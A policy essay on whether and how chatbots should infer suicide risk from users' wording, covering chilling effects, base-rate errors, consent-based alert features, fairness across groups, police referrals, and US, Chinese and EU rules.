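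Learning about surveillance can also change people's behaviour even if nothing has happened to them. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance.

None of these studies tested chatbot users, so nobody knows how large the effect would be among them, but it could matter without being enormous. Suppose 1,000 users would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and an ordinary supportive reply would help 100 of them. If the chatbot also alerts relatives, it helps 12% of the users who tell it instead of 10%. But if fear of the alerts stops 300 users from telling it, it helps 84 of the remaining 700, which is 16 fewer than without alerts. In this example, alerts do net harm if they stop more than one user in six from speaking up.

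On this view, the chatbot should respond to what the invented user writes, including what she implies, and ignore the change in her wording. She would expect any reader to notice if she wrote that everyone would be better off without her, but she would not expect anyone to have counted her pronouns for two weeks.

### Responding to need without scoring risk

In its guideline *Self-harm* (2022), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks professionals to focus on the person's needs and how to keep them safe. NICE tells them not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home.

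Saltz and Leibowicz report a similar debate among clinicians worldwide. Someone labeled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, while someone labeled "high-risk" may no longer be in acute distress but still be harmed within the mental health system. They also describe protective factors, such as reasons for living and supportive relationships, that make an attempt less likely even in people with serious risk factors. A chatbot can encourage these in anyone who is struggling, whatever their risk.

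If the invented user mentioned that she had been sleeping badly since the break-up, a chatbot following this approach would offer help with sleep and ask how she was coping. It would do the same for a user whose pronoun use hadn't changed. If the invented user showed no distress, it would carry on as normal.

I​n my reading of NICE's advice there is one difficulty for chatbots.

 

NICE wrote its guidance for services where people have already sought help and a professional carries out a full assessment that includes discussing risk. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users still has to identify which conversations show distress, and it will make mistakes. But wrongly concluding that someone is upset usually does less harm than wrongly concluding that they are suicidal. The approach works least well when danger is immediate, because someone then has to judge how urgent the situation is.

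### Acting only with prior agreement

Some people with recurring mental illness write advance directives while they are well, stating what they want to happen in a crisis. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature applies a similar idea by letting users choose someone in advance. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the feature in OpenAI's announcement, saying that this choice can make it easier to reach out while preserving "choice and autonomy". The focus groups that NPR described had asked for the same option.

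The current rules in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* partly address the privacy objection. Reviewers don't read a conversation for this purpose unless ChatGPT has first told the user that it may notify the contact. The help page limits alerts to talk of suicide, whereas the launch announcement covered self-harm, so an adult who discloses non-suicidal self-injury may not set off an alert. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* covers serious self-harm concerns and possible signs of disordered eating.

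What a person agreed to earlier can conflict with what they want later. A user can remove her trusted contact at any time, even during a crisis, so her present wishes override her earlier ones. A teenager can unlink a parent's account, but the parent then gets a notification.

A chatbot should do only what the invented user signed up for. If she had asked it to mention changes in her writing, it could do so. If she had only named a trusted contact, it should not alert that person about her pronoun use, because she agreed only to alerts about suicidal statements. Like Trusted Contact, this approach does nothing for people who never sign up.

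### Asking a question and stating an inference

A chatbot could tell the invented user, "Your language suggests that you may be suicidal." This would be wrong for about 97 in 100 users like her. It would also reveal that a system had been analysing her writing style. She would have no good way to contest the suggestion, because someone hiding suicidal thoughts would also deny them.

Asking the user directly about suicidal thoughts lets her decide whether to disclose them, and her answer is much better evidence than her pronoun use. If 60% of users with suicidal thoughts and 1% of other users would say yes, a yes would raise the probability that she has such thoughts from 3% to about 65%. A no would lower it only to about 1%, so the chatbot should not treat a denial as proof of safety.

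Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), a method that crisis workers teach to members of the public who have no clinical training. Trainees learn to ask someone about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to seek help and direct them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots could play this role.

The chatbot still needs a reason for asking that it can honestly give. If she asks "Why do you want to know?", it can answer "You said you haven't slept since Tuesday." Answering "Your absolutist words went up by half" would reveal the same covert analysis as the statement did. So the chatbot should probably ask how she is when something she has written gives it a reason to, and ask about suicide directly if her answer is worrying.

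### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A marker can be unfair even if it has the same false-alarm rate in every group. Suppose suicidal users in one group use "I" words more than other users do, by 0.22 standard deviations, but in a second group there is no difference. If a company sets a cut-off for each group that flags 5% of non-suicidal users, it will flag about 8% of suicidal users in the first group but only 5% in the second. Members of the second group would face the same intrusion, even though the marker detects suicidal users among them no better than chance. The finding that "I" words were associated with depression in white but not Black Americans makes this a realistic possibility.

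Using the same cut-off for everyone would also flag some groups more than others. In the German chat service, female users used more "I" words than male users, so the cut-off would flag more of them, although men die by suicide at much higher rates than women. It would also tend to flag fewer speakers of languages such as Chinese, in which people often leave out the word for "I". Comparing people with their own usual rate would correct for these differences in usage, but it wouldn't make the marker meaningful in a group where it has no link with suicidal thoughts.

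Some kinds of fairness conflict when groups differ in risk. Attempts are rarer among adults than adolescents, so if a detector is equally sensitive and specific for both groups, a smaller share of its adult flags will be correct (0.3%, against 0.9% for adolescents, in the earlier example). Making the flags equally reliable would require a stricter threshold for adults, which would miss more adults in danger.

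Saltz and Leibowicz cite World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of suicide deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, but their primer draws mainly on English-language research and US companies. A detector that works best in English may be less accurate in the countries where most suicide deaths occur.

### Whether companies contact the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that, after human review, the company might report threats against other people to the police. It was "currently" not reporting self-harm cases, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

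OpenAI announced an exception for teenagers the following month. According to OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company will try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts, and if it can't reach them, it will contact the authorities if harm is imminent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described this process as still in development. The company's current help page on parental controls advises parents to call the emergency services if they fear immediate danger, but doesn't mention OpenAI calling them.

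Later statements about adults are consistent with the 2025 policy but don't repeat it. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI commits to notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it says it shows crisis resources, encourages contact with professionals or loved ones, and directs people to emergency help in the most serious cases. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police.

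This promise is conditional, because the Trusted Contact terms allow OpenAI to share information related to trusted contacts with authorities when the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned self-harm. Even if all of them did, 200 in a quarter is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 90,000 users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI plans to publish a fuller safety report in early 2027.

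### State laws in the United States

New York and California both require companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing such statements. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that remembers its users could well fall within California's definition.

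The dates come from Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. The New York penalty comes from Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| What sets off the duty | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm |
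| Detection | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | "Reasonable efforts" to detect such expressions |
| Referral | A notice pointing to crisis services | A notice pointing to crisis services |
| Reporting | Protocol on the company's website, and a yearly report to the state from 1 July 2027 | No yearly report |
| Enforcement | People who suffer injury can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

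Neither law would require a chatbot to do anything about the invented user, because she has expressed nothing about suicide or self-harm. Neither requires a company to alert relatives or the police.

California's law does not define "evidence-based methods". A company would struggle to defend counting "I" words and absolutist words as a way to measure suicidal ideation, because they correlate only weakly with suicidal thoughts. In its published protocol, Anthropic calls its approach evidence-based and refers to in-house expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but names no particular measure and gives no accuracy figures.

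The yearly reports will also be hard to interpret, because the only number they must contain is how many times the company referred users to crisis services. The two detectors compared earlier caught the same number of true cases, but the one with 95% specificity would produce over 20 times as many referrals as the one with 99.9%. Anthropic's banner also appears for fiction about suicide and for users worried about someone else, so a count of every banner would include those cases.

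According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier, July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular independent audits. By September, self-reporting had replaced the audits and the bill had lost some of its supporters, according to a later analysis by the Legislature. The final law also limits the reports to the items it lists, so they can't include error rates for different languages or groups.

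Another provision requires companies to report their protocols for prohibiting a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer might read that as a reason to stop a chatbot from asking about suicidal thoughts, even though asking directly appears to be safe and chatbots already do it too rarely. The legislature could fix this by stating that supportive questions are allowed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyses a January 2026 bill that aimed to strengthen SB 243.

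Other state laws limit what AI may do in mental health care. California's AB 489 prohibits companies from implying that a licensed health professional provides their AI's output (Epstein Becker Green, *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). A chatbot that announced a user's "suicide risk level" in clinical language might come close to violating this law. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, although New York requires companion apps to do something similar by looking for suicidal statements.

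### China and the European Union

China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive duties in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, while protecting their privacy. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly users would have to provide these contacts at registration. The draft comes closest to the view that a company must act on what it sees, and complying would require more staff than most companies have.

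The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. An estimate of someone's suicide risk would very probably qualify, even if it came from counting pronouns. A company would usually need the person's explicit consent to produce one. The regulation has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data it applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Facebook excluded the EU when it expanded its suicide detection system in 2017.

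On its help page, OpenAI cites "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for handling a trusted contact's details in relevant countries. That basis can be sufficient for a name and an email address, but not, on its own, for health data about the user.

The EU AI Act's provisions on emotion recognition don't cover analysis of typed words alone, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A chatbot that judged a user's distress from the sound of her voice could fall within the definition.
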